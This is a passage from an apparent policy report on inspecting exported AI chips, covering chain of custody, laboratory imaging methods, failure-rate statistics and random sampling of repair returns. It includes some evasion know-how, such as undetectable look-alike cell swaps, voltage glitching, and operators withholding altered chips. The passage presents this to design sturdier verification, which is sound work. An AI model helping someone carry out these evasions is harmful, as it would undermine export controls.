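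Anti-doping officials have the same problem with athletes, who might tamper with a sample if left alone. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Testing*, athletes normally get no advance notice. An official keeps the athlete in sight from first contact until the sample is complete, and the athlete must provide the first urine passed after notification. Athletes may attend a medal ceremony or get medical treatment first if someone stays with them. A sealed tray can likewise finish its work before the inspectors take it.

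A seal doesn't stop commands sent over the network, so the GPUs sign twice. The operator could also wreck the chip, for example by overheating it, and claim the damage was accidental. If a tray is dead, the inspectors should still take it to the laboratory and draw several more trays.

The main weakness of random return requests, one of the export checks that Avellar proposes, is that the owner handles the chip alone for a day or two before inspectors receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick a chip's serial number from a registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline gives some assurance that the chip was already in the country, and inspectors don't have to travel to the data center. But Avellar warns that the owner could put the right serial number on a different chip or send a replica,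 so embassy staff would need training to spot both. Return requests therefore seem useful for checking where chips are, but receiving a chip with no signs of tampering would be weak evidence that the operator hadn't altered the one inspectors asked for.

### Transport and storage

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has tested a similar journey. Its *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes sending a practice sample from Singapore to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, and from there to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States.

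The team sealed the sample on January 25, and it reached the OPCW's laboratory on January 30. The British laboratory unpacked its share on February 1, the South African one on February 4 and the American one on February 7. Bad weather delayed the British shipment by a night. The American shipment waited three days in Luxembourg because an airport clearance arrived late and the carrier flew to Los Angeles only twice a week. The laboratories' reports arrived 11 to 18 days after unpacking.

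A tray isn't toxic, so airlines have less reason to refuse it, but customs could still hold it up because it is valuable and subject to export controls. The two days of travel in the log would be realistic within one country but optimistic across a border.

In the exercise, fiber-optic seals protected the containers in transit. An OPCW escort took charge of the documents, so the couriers didn't need clearance to handle the samples. Chip inspectors could also hire ordinary freight companies if they sealed the containers and had an escort take charge of the documents. They should also pack a shock recorder, because the parties would dispute who was responsible if a board arrived cracked.

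Storage may be riskier than the journey, because the sample stays in one place for longer. Russia controlled the laboratory building at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and its security officers secretly opened urine bottles at night so that clean urine could replace the athletes' own. The bottles had numbered seals and were supposedly tamper-proof. Staff passed them out of the secure area through a hole in the laboratory wall, as Richard McLaren reported in a 2016 investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency.

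A storeroom that neither side can enter alone makes this harder. Before the practice sample arrived, the OPCW put seals on its laboratory's windows and emergency exits, added cameras and required two people to enter the sample archive together. It still concluded that real samples would need guards around the clock.

The laboratory also needs a way to reseal the tray after each session. UKAD, Britain's anti-doping agency, requires sample bottles that a laboratory can reseal with a new, uniquely numbered seal. If board 2 gets a new number each time someone opens its packaging, an unrecorded opening is easier to spot.

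### Why a chip has no B sample

Other inspection systems settle many disputes by dividing the sample. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, chemical inspectors split a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site, and set aside five for laboratories elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyze any sample that leaves the site. Nuclear inspectors wipe the same surface with several cloths. They send some to laboratories under code numbers that hide where the cloths came from, and keep others in reserve.

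Under the anti-doping *Testing Procedure* from SEARADO, Southeast Asia's regional anti-doping organization, the athlete chooses a sealed kit, checks it for tampering and divides the urine between an A bottle and a B bottle. The laboratory tests the A sample first. If it finds a banned substance in it, the B sample can be used to confirm the result, and the athlete is cleared if the B sample doesn't confirm it.

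Anti-doping laboratories can check one bottle of an athlete's urine against a second because both contain the same urine. Half a chip can't serve as a check on the other half, since a chip's parts all differ and an added circuit might occupy one tiny corner. The most revealing examinations also remove the chip layer by layer, so a second laboratory can study the first one's images but can't repeat the examination.

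Board 2, the sister board in the same tray, is the closest thing to a B sample in anti-doping. If both boards have the same alteration, the operator will struggle to blame the laboratory. But a clean board 2 doesn't clear board 1, because the operator may have altered only one of them. In anti-doping, a clean B sample cancels the original finding. Under that rule, an operator could easily evade a finding by altering only one board in each tray. A match on board 2 should therefore count as confirmation, but a mismatch should not overturn the original finding.

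If the operator altered one of the two boards and the laboratory examines only one, chosen at random, it has a 50 percent chance of picking the unaltered one.

The laboratory should begin with tests that leave the chip intact, and should give both sides the raw images. A second laboratory can repeat these tests before anyone cuts into the chip. If something looks wrong, the first laboratory stops until both sides are in the room. Each side then writes down what it expects the next layer to show, which makes it harder to invent an explanation afterward. Having both sides present goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host a right to watch analysis on site but not at outside laboratories.

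**Control boards.** In the 2003 exercise, each laboratory received three vials that looked the same: the sample, a control with a known chemical added, and a blank. All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank. All three also found the same chemical in the sample, but one laboratory found a second after concentrating the liquid.

A chip laboratory could receive the suspect board along with two controls: a genuine board and one that the inspecting body has deliberately altered. If the laboratory missed the known alteration, a clean result for the suspect board would deserve little confidence. Code numbers would need to cover the boards' serial numbers, and the controls should come from machines that have run for about as long as the suspect board's, so that wear doesn't reveal which boards are controls. The parties should also agree in advance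 how thoroughly each laboratory will examine the boards. Otherwise, two honest laboratories could disagree simply because one did more work.

Controls make each examination more expensive, since they add two boards that the laboratory may destroy. The inspecting body could send controls with only some of the samples, without telling the laboratory which ones.

### Ownership and compensation

The tray may belong to a leasing company that has never visited the data center. The company should retain ownership while the tray is away, but the inspecting body should have the right to keep, test and partly destroy it. The contracts that pass on the duty to allow inspections can include this right.

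Without a fixed price, compensation can be slow. Under US law on chemical inspections, an owner can sue the federal government if inspectors take property without fair compensation, but normally has to give a year's notice before filing in the Court of Federal Claims. The government uses that year to look for a diplomatic solution. This process might be tolerable for a rare dispute, but it is a poor way to pay for hardware that inspectors take routinely.

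A chip regime could publish a price for each tray model and either pay it within days or supply an equivalent tray. At the B300 rental price used earlier, four GPUs rent for about $1,040 a day, so a tray away for 70 days costs about $73,000 in lost use. Quick replacement reduces that loss to a few hours of use.

Avellar suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security keep a stock of chips to lend to operators while the selected ones are at the laboratory. An operator might fear that a tray supplied by a government contained a listening device. It would probably prefer to use one of its own spares and have the inspecting body pay for a new tray from the manufacturer later.

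If the laboratory finds tampering, the inspecting body should still pay an innocent owner and recover the money from whoever altered the tray. Otherwise leasing companies would have a reason to oppose inspections.

Theft of secrets is harder to prove, and the loss is harder to value. Under the U.S. Code, a company must present initial evidence that inspectors took or revealed its confidential information, and the government must then disprove the claim. A similar rule would reassure chip owners, who could rarely show exactly how a secret leaked. It would also give the inspecting body a strong reason to keep the custody log complete.

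An operator may not want board 2 back after it has spent weeks outside the operator's control. The operator should be able to have the board destroyed and accept payment instead.

### Sending a chip across a border

Export controls could block the shipment of a sample even if everyone involved wanted to send it. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains a January 2026 rule that made it easier to get licenses to ship certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, from the United States to China. License applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still faced a presumption of denial.

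If inspectors took an H200 server from Shanghai to a laboratory in Singapore, they might be unable to send it back. Even moving it to a laboratory across Shanghai could count as a transfer, because a different organization would hold it. An inspection agreement would need a standing license that covered moving samples in both directions, including the sister board and any controls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent. Officials may not seize or open samples that its inspectors carry, and the samples are exempt from customs duties. Governments would give up more by extending these protections to advanced chips, because smugglers could use sample shipments as cover. Limiting the number of trays in each shipment and requiring the laboratory to confirm their arrival would keep that risk small.

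### Whose laboratory

Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) already requires third-party testing in the United States to verify the performance of AI chips bound for China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, relevant expertise and no financial stake in the final recipient. These conditions protect the United States from a dishonest buyer, but China would have little reason to trust the same laboratory to judge whether a Chinese operator had tampered with its chips.

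The OPCW avoids relying on one country by approving laboratories in many. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (March 2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in China, Russia and the United States and one in Iran. Four were under suspension. A laboratory needs outside accreditation and must score three As, or two As and a B, in its last three proficiency tests. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the tests also cover chain of custody, and the organization doesn't publicly reveal which laboratories work on a case.

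A chip regime could copy the tests and the suspensions, but it would have fewer laboratories to choose from, because few can image the smallest features of a modern processor. A laboratory that images a chip layer by layer also learns a good deal about its design, whereas one that finds nerve agent in a vial learns little about the factory it came from. Nvidia would therefore resist sending its newest chips to a Chinese government laboratory, and Chinese chipmakers would resist sending theirs to an American one.

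A laboratory in a third country seems the most likely compromise for an agreement between the United States and China. Specialists from both sides could work together there on instruments that both had checked, and the detailed images could stay in the building. The United States would have to be more flexible than it was about chemicals. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* prohibits sending any sample that chemical inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The country can still meet the two-laboratory rule because it has two approved laboratories of its own. If Congress set the same condition for chips, other countries would probably demand it too, and each would examine its own chips at home. Foreign observers and control boards would then be the main protection against a false result.

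## What a laboratory can find inside a chip

A laboratory should begin with tests that leave a chip working and cut into it only at the end. The methods that show the finest detail cover very little of the chip, so examiners need the results of coarser ones to decide where to look. An accelerator's package contains several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that carry its circuits. The last two methods in the table require taking a die out of the package first.

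| Method | Finest detail | Time | Changes it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and firmware tests | Behavior only | A few days on a bench (estimate) | Altered firmware, missing functions, some hidden circuits |
| X-ray tomography of the package | 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer | Hours to a day (estimate) | Added parts or wires, a swapped die |
| Infrared imaging through the silicon | About 1 micrometer | Seconds per picture, but up to tens of days for a detailed scan of a whole chip | Added or resized blocks of circuitry, holes in the silicon |
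| Electron microscopy | A few nanometers | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 square millimeters of one layer | Added or replaced logic, rerouted wires |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nanometers | 40 hours for about 130 cubic micrometers | Changes to single wires and transistors in a chosen spot |

### Tests that leave the chip working

The laboratory would first run the board on a bench and compare each chip's speed, power draw and stored firmware with those of a reference chip. This should catch altered firmware and cheap substitutes. It is much harder to find a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that does nothing until a rare condition triggers it.

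Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, had a language model write programs that push a processor into rare internal states, hoping to activate such a circuit. On two small open-source processors, the programs triggered more than 80 percent of the rarest events. The researchers knew which events to target because they had studied a public design for a similar processor. Nvidia hasn't published one for its GPUs, so a laboratory would need the company's help to do the same. Even then, a Trojan's designer can choose a trigger too rare for any realistic test to set off, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*.

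X-ray tomography combines pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image. Commercial machines typically show details of 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). That is fine enough to reveal an extra component or a swapped die, but not transistors, which are far smaller. Accelerator packages are also hard to inspect. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) notes that layered structures and materials of similar density can hide defects and make inspection slower and more expensive.

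A newer method maps the magnetic fields that electric currents produce. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) used it to locate a short circuit inside a stacked iPhone chip package. The method might also reveal an added wire if current is flowing through the wire during the test.

A laboratory can use the same infrared method as inspectors on site, but with better equipment and more time. Becker (2025), in *Open-IRIS*, built an imager for less than $1,000 that resolves details as small as 3.47 micrometers. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, puts the price of a commercial laser-scanning system at about $1 million.

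bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog, shows what a system of that kind can do with a chip made on a 22-nanometer process. Without an inspection, someone could hide several kilobytes of memory in the chip with no noticeable effect on its size or power use. In the infrared images, any added block of memory would stand out, leaving room for a few dozen hidden bytes at most. But the chip's makers packaged it for this kind of inspection and published some of its source code, which makes it a much easier subject than an accelerator.

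Detailed infrared scans can also be slow. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimated that a high-resolution scan of a chip-sized area would take between several hours and tens of days with conventional equipment.

### Opening the package

*CRESS* (2026) describes the usual steps for inspecting a chip destructively. Technicians remove the die from its package with chemicals or tools, then cut through one sample to measure its layers and identify its materials. Using those measurements, they strip the layers from another sample one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Because the microscope images only surfaces, they have to destroy each layer to photograph the next.

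Preparing a chip for examination can ruin the evidence. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), a survey of specialists who diagnose faulty chips, reports that exposing a structure can smear the boundaries between materials or remove the traces an examiner is looking for. When asked which methods most needed improvement, 72 percent of respondents chose nondestructive ones. In an inspection, an operator could blame a suspicious mark on clumsy preparation, unless the genuine control board went through the same steps and shows no such mark.

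### How well microscopy catches altered circuits

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether examiners could find tiny changes in chips without knowing where to look. It used four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer features.

One team secretly made ten changes to each chip's design file to imitate four added logic cells and six replaced ones. A logic cell is a small group of transistors that performs one operation. The other team removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the file.

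The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. It missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometer chip, and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same pictures in 2026. Their software locates vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It combines 50 examples of each cell type into a clean pattern, then checks whether any cell fits another type better than the type named in the file. The table compares the two studies only on replaced cells.

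| Process | Area imaged | Microscope time | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

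The new method missed nothing, but the first team had chosen its replacements more or less at random, and a careful attacker would choose ones that are harder to detect. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of 28-nanometer cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. Most pairs consist of an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. By swapping two such cells in the design of a small processor, they gave every program full control of it. They checked the altered design in simulation but did not manufacture it.

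A designer can prevent these swaps by leaving out the confusable cells, which made the test design only 0.013 percent larger, but that doesn't help with chips already in data centers. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer processes to have even more look-alike cells, though 28 nanometers was the newest they tested. Some attackers could also change a transistor's chemical doping without changing its shape, which ordinary electron microscopy would also miss. Both studies photographed only the lowest layer, so they couldn't have found a change confined to the wiring above it.

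### Three-dimensional X-ray images

Ptychography reconstructs an image from the patterns that X-rays form as they pass through a sample. The X-rays leave the piece they image largely intact, so a second laboratory could scan it again. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes how Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a record resolution of 4 nanometers when they imaged part of a commercial chip made on a 7-nanometer process. They published the work in *Nature*.

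The data collection took 40 hours. At the team's rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second, 40 hours covers about 130 cubic micrometers, the volume of a cube about 5 micrometers on a side. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Physics Today reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one.

Reconstructing the image can take longer than scanning the chip. For *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, researchers scanned a larger piece of a 16-nanometer chip, about 9,200 cubic micrometers, in 12.5 hours. The first stage of conventional reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight GPUs.

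In a follow-up paper, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to speed up scanning by using the regular way factories build chips in layers.

Fonseca and colleagues at NIST avoided using a synchrotron by adding an X-ray detector to an electron microscope. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a 130-nanometer chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers. The same job had previously taken them about 240 hours. But they had to thin the sample until only six circuit layers remained, so the chip could not have gone back into service.

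### Why current accelerators are harder

Nvidia's B300 has about 208 billion transistors on two dies of roughly 800 square millimeters each. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometer chip, photographing one layer of both dies would take one microscope almost seven years of continuous operation. At the 2026 false-alarm rate for that chip, the comparison would produce about 150,000 false alarms. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 1,200 hours, although better software could probably dismiss most of them.

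Ptychography is even further from covering a whole chip. If the circuitry is 5 micrometers thick, imaging all of it at the 2024 speed would take about 280,000 years. At forty times that speed, it would still take 7,000 years, so the method is useful only for spots that examiners already suspect.

The memory adds more silicon to search. A B300 has eight memory stacks, each with 12 layers of memory chips on top of a base die. To photograph a lower layer, technicians would have to remove the layers above without damaging it. Some newer processors will also have power wiring on the back of the die, which would block infrared light and interfere with the microscopy that Puschner and colleagues used.

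Examiners also have little public data to practice on. The Bochum dataset pairs microscope images with design files, but its newest chip was made on a 28-nanometer process, several generations older than those used for current accelerators. Huang wants people to build databases of what genuine chips look like. These could also reveal when a manufacturer has revised a die without announcing it. Without such records, an examiner could mistake a legitimate revision for tampering.

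### Changes in the factory and changes after sale

Someone who alters a chip before manufacture can make very small changes, because they only have to edit the design file or the masks that print it onto silicon. Every chip printed from those masks has the same change, so examiners can check a whole production run by taking apart a few chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors confirm the design of a small number of randomly selected chips.

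*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which inspectors choose some chips for destructive imaging and rely on the rest. The sample should include chips sold to different customers, because a factory could use a second set of masks for one buyer's chips.

An operator who wants to alter a finished chip has much cruder options. Ruhr University Bochum explains that its researchers changed their design files instead of their chips because they couldn't build new circuits into finished silicon. Engineers sometimes repair prototypes with an ion beam, which can dig down to a wire and cut it or lay a new one. Such an edit probably leaves a hole or a patch of fresh metal large enough to find with infrared light or X-rays. X-rays should also show whether an operator has swapped a die or hidden a component inside the package.

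These changes are easier to find on any one chip, but the operator makes them one chip at a time, so finding none on one chip gives less assurance about the others. It therefore makes sense to use the quick methods on many chips from data centers and full microscopy on only a few chips from each production run.

Some attacks leave no mark in the silicon. For example, an attacker can make a processor skip a security check by briefly lowering its voltage. The only evidence might then be an extra part on the board or the firmware the attacker loaded afterward.

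### What the designer has to reveal

A laboratory can look for an operator's changes without the design file by comparing a suspect chip with a reference chip of the same version. It would miss a change made in the factory if the reference chip had the same change. To catch factory changes, examiners need the design file, and therefore the designer's cooperation.

The designer can also save examiners a lot of time. The part of the chip that stores keys and checks firmware may occupy only a few square millimeters. If Nvidia shows them where it is, they can photograph that area first instead of searching 1,600 square millimeters.

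This help could expose valuable secrets. A design file shows a competitor how the whole chip is laid out. The cell library belongs to the manufacturer, and a cross-section reveals the manufacturer's materials and dimensions. The memory usually comes from another company, which has its own secrets to protect. Even the Bochum researchers, who made their files public, concealed whose libraries they used. The most dangerous information may be the layout of the circuits that protect the keys, because an attacker could use it to plan where to probe.

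A designer could share less by providing a file that lists only the position and type of each cell. The software that Puschner and colleagues wrote uses this information and learns what each type looks like from the chip itself. The designer could load the file onto an isolated computer that reports only the places that don't match. Examiners would still need the wiring plans to check the upper layers. The designer should also give the inspecting body a hash of the full file before the first chips ship, so that the designer can't later edit the file to match an altered chip.

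None of this would satisfy a state that distrusts the chip's designer. A perfect match shows that the factory followed the design file, but the file may already contain a backdoor. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design file has no backdoor.

### How many chips a laboratory could examine

No published figure exists for a laboratory of this kind, so the numbers here are estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

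If the electrical tests, X-rays and infrared imaging took five working days per chip on one set of equipment, a laboratory with five sets could examine about 250 chips a year without destroying any of them.

Suppose the laboratory also has five electron microscopes, each running 6,000 hours a year, and photographs 5 square millimeters of the lowest layer of each chip. At the imaging speed in the 28-nanometer study, each chip would take about 190 hours, so the laboratory could examine about 160 a year. Newer chips need finer pictures, which take longer, but microscopes designed for chip imaging should be faster than the one in that study. The estimate assumes these effects cancel out.

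Those 5 square millimeters are about 0.3 percent of a B300's processor area. If the laboratory photographed the whole lowest layer instead, all five microscopes together would need two years for one chip. If examiners also photographed one chip from each of two control boards for every suspect chip, only about 50 of the 160 chips would come from data centers under inspection.

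## Using repairs and returned chips as inspection opportunities

Large clusters already produce a steady supply of failed chips that a laboratory could examine. Technicians remove some of the accelerators that fail, and many of those go back to the maker or to a repair depot. Here, "returned chip" means any failed chip, board or tray on this route. Examining one takes no computing time away from the operator, because it has already stopped working. Repair technicians also open trays, fit spares and pack hardware for shipping, so inspections could make use of much of that work.

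### What happens to a failed accelerator

Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe the repair process at Google, which runs both GPUs and its own TPUs:

1. Monitoring software notices a problem and takes the machine out of service.
2. The machine runs tests for many hours. If it passes, it goes back to work.
3. If it fails, software picks out the part most likely to be at fault. One machine has more than 100 replaceable parts.
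4. A technician tries a repair, usually starting with the mildest. For a faulty CPU, that means unplugging it and plugging it back in, then replacing it, then replacing the motherboard.
5. The machine repeats the tests. After several failed attempts, an expert takes over.

Many faults end with the first unplugging, so nothing leaves the building. The wait for a technician is typically even longer than the tests.

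Operators can sometimes drain a machine before step 1. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that Meta removes a machine at once after a serious fault, but lets its current job finish after a milder warning. A spare then takes over. The 2 percent spare trays that Lenovo recommends may be too few for some clusters. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of a research system with A100 and H100 GPUs, projects that operators would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with GPU failures.

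Practices vary, but a removed part typically waits in a storeroom until the operator ships it to the maker or a depot, where technicians test it again. Engineers may take a few parts apart to find out why they failed. The depot repairs some of the others for reuse and scraps the rest. Nvidia usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

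The table marks where an inspector could join in.

| Stage | What an inspector could do | Extra downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the idle machine | Have its working chips sign a fresh challenge | None, if this runs alongside the tests |
| Wait for a technician | Seal the tray and photograph it in its slot | None |
| Repair | Photograph the boards while the lid is off | A few minutes, or none if a spare has taken over |
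| Failed part in the storeroom | X-ray it and look for added components | None |
| Repair depot | Examine boards from many operators in one place | None |
| Maker's failure analysis | Compare the engineers' images with a reference chip | None |
| Refurbishment or destruction | Check the firmware before reuse, or witness the destruction | None |
| Replacement part in the storeroom | Examine it fully and record its timing pattern | None |

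The repair depot would be the most efficient place for careful inspection, because a few inspectors with good equipment could cover many data centers. Inspection there is also the last chance to stop an altered board from going into another customer's machine as a refurbished part. But by then the operator has had unsupervised access to the board for days or weeks. Sealing the tray while it waits for a technician would cover most of that time.

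A failed chip is harder to examine than a working one. If it won't start, it can't sign a challenge or run a timing test, so inspectors have to rely on its label and X-ray images. But technicians often have to replace a whole board, so one failure can also give inspectors as many as seven working chips to test.

### Comparing inspections with ordinary replacements

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different use of the repair process. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick exported chips at random and have their owners mail them in. Fist and Grunewald estimate that examining 1 chip in 2,000 each year would be enough to detect large-scale smuggling. They answer the objection that removing GPUs would disrupt data centers by saying that data centers already have a routine for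 swapping failed ones, and that failures probably cause 10 to 100 times as many swaps as the inspections would.

Fist and Grunewald base their failure rate on Titan, a US supercomputer whose GPUs lasted about three years on average, which means about 28 percent failed each year. The manufacturer's specification implied 16 years between failures, about five times longer. Nvidia's specification for the A100 gives 108 years, and dividing that by five gives about 22 years, or roughly 5 percent failing each year. As a best case, they use Nvidia's most favorable A100 figure without adjustment, which gives 0.67 percent. Out of 2,000 chips, operators would replace 100 a year in the main estimate and 13 in the best case, compared with one removed for inspection.

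The fivefold adjustment rests on one old machine, Titan, which may have been unusual. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model that draws on the same data, notes that the GPUs installed in 2017 to replace failing ones lasted significantly longer. This fits a flaw in the original batch better than a general rule that GPUs do five times worse than their specifications.

Newer data allow a better comparison, though few operators publish replacement counts. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 13 GPU hardware failures among 504 B200 GPUs in South Korea over 55 days. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eight hardware failures in a year among 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The table also includes Meta's records and the replacement rate Avellar cites for the Illinois supercomputing center.

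| Cluster | What the figure counts | Rate per year | Per 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | GPU failures | 28% | 560 |
| Fist and Grunewald, main estimate | Expected failures | 5% | 100 |
| Fist and Grunewald, best case | Expected failures | 0.67% | 13 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Stops blamed on GPUs or their memory | 9% | 180 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Stops blamed on GPUs or their memory | About 3% | About 60 |
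| 128 second-hand V100s | Hardware failures | 6.25% | 125 |
| 504 B200s | GPU hardware failures | 17% | 340 |
| 504 B200s | The one GPU replacement described in detail | 1.3% | 26 |
| Illinois center | GPU replacements | 0.45% | 9 |

The rate for Meta's 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 stops a day per 1,000 servers, and attributed 205 of the 678 stops they classified to faulty GPUs or their main memory. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported much higher hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed vendor repair. The table omits IBM's figures because they cover hardware in general.

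### Why 9 percent is probably too high

The Llama 3 rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which attributes 148 training interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. If each of these 220 faults had led to a GPU being replaced, the replacement rate would be about 9 percent a year, based on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, but many of the faults probably didn't require a new GPU.

Resetting or restarting the GPU fixes many faults. In the South Korean cluster, most of the error codes that Lablup recorded required only a reset or restart. GPUs can also use spare memory rows in place of faulty ones. Nvidia calls for replacing the GPU when permanent faults have used up eight spare rows in one bank, a subdivision of the memory.

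The same machine can also fail repeatedly. One machine accounted for three of the ten failures that Lablup could trace through error codes, and another failed twice in a day. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 stops caused by corrupted numbers to seven machines. Counting each of those stops as a separate replacement would overstate the number of parts replaced about fivefold.

Sometimes the GPU isn't the faulty part. Wen and colleagues found that when several GPUs disappeared from a machine at once, Google's software recommended repairing the data connections in 76 percent of cases and the GPUs in 8.5 percent.

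Error counts can also miss replacements. One GPU in the South Korean cluster used 254 spare memory rows in about 55 days without logging a serious error. Its server then stopped detecting it, and the operator replaced it. Technicians may also replace healthy GPUs while looking for a fault. Still, the two lowest newer figures in the table are the only ones based on actual replacements, so a true rate of 1 or 2 percent a year would not be surprising.

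Fist and Grunewald's comparison still holds after these corrections, but only if inspectors take very few chips. Even the Illinois center would replace nine GPUs for each one that inspectors removed. Inspecting 1 percent a year, however, would mean removing 20 out of every 2,000 chips, more than twice as many as would fail at the Illinois rate. The comparison also leaves out interruptions, which can cost far more than swaps unless inspectors wait for the next failure.

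### What a thousand clean returns prove

Fist and Grunewald's plan depends on inspectors choosing the chips. Inspecting only the chips that fail would add no swaps, but the operator would then largely decide which chips inspectors saw.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips and the operator has altered 2,000 of them. At an annual failure rate of 5 percent, 1,020 chips fail in about 11 weeks, including about 20 altered ones. If the operator withholds those 20 and returns the other 1,000, inspectors will find no altered chips even if they examine every chip returned.

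Those thousand clean chips are almost no evidence about the chips still installed, because this operator will always return clean chips, whether it has altered 2,000 chips or 50,000. If they had been a random sample of the cluster, they would be overwhelming evidence of honesty, since the chance of missing every altered chip would be about one in 600 million.

Holding back every altered chip takes discipline, though. If repair staff accidentally let through one altered chip in 20, inspectors would have a 64 percent chance of detecting at least one of the first 20 that fail, assuming that their examination would reveal the alteration. About 100 altered chips would fail over a year, which raises the chance above 99 percent. An operator could reduce the risk by telling its repair staff which chips to hold back, but then more people would know about the scheme. The operator could also restore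 the original firmware before returning a chip.

Returns would be a skewed sample even if every operator were honest, because some machines fail repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues call these machines "lemon nodes" and identified 40 in two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 GPUs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a language model trained on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the operator kept them out of large training runs. Inspectors who rely on returns would see these machines often but rarely see the reliable ones that do most of the training.

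Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in one cluster as in the other, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier use may be the reason. An operator could therefore also give its altered chips light work so that fewer of them fail. This would help the operator less than holding chips back, because if altered chips failed at a third of the normal rate, a thousand honest returns from the same cluster would still include about seven of them.

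### Putting randomly chosen trays in the repair batch

The best remedy is for inspectors to add trays they choose to each batch of repairs. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, technicians in the 100,000-chip cluster would handle about 96 failed chips a week. If inspectors also drew six trays a week at random from the full list, and technicians pulled them out the next time a failure stopped the job, the technicians would handle about 6 percent more trays.

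Over a year, inspectors would examine 312 random trays. If the operator had altered the chips in 1 percent of all trays, the inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of examining at least one of them. If they examined only one tray a week, the chance would be 41 percent. Using the earlier estimate of $260 per tray for a hands-on inspection, the lost chip time would be worth about $81,000 a year.

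As with any draw, inspectors should seal the chosen trays immediately. Trays already out for repair should stay on the list, because otherwise the operator could keep an altered tray out of the draw by declaring it broken.

Inspectors could also use the random trays to judge how far to trust the returns. If they find altered boards in the random trays but none among hundreds of returns, somebody is probably filtering the returns.

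Fist and Grunewald suggest that the government keep about 100 chips in reserve, mainly for small customers, to replace those it calls in for inspection. Large data centers could use their own spares. An altered tray could sit among the spares until inspectors leave, so the sample drawn for inspection should include spares.

### Matching returns with the registry

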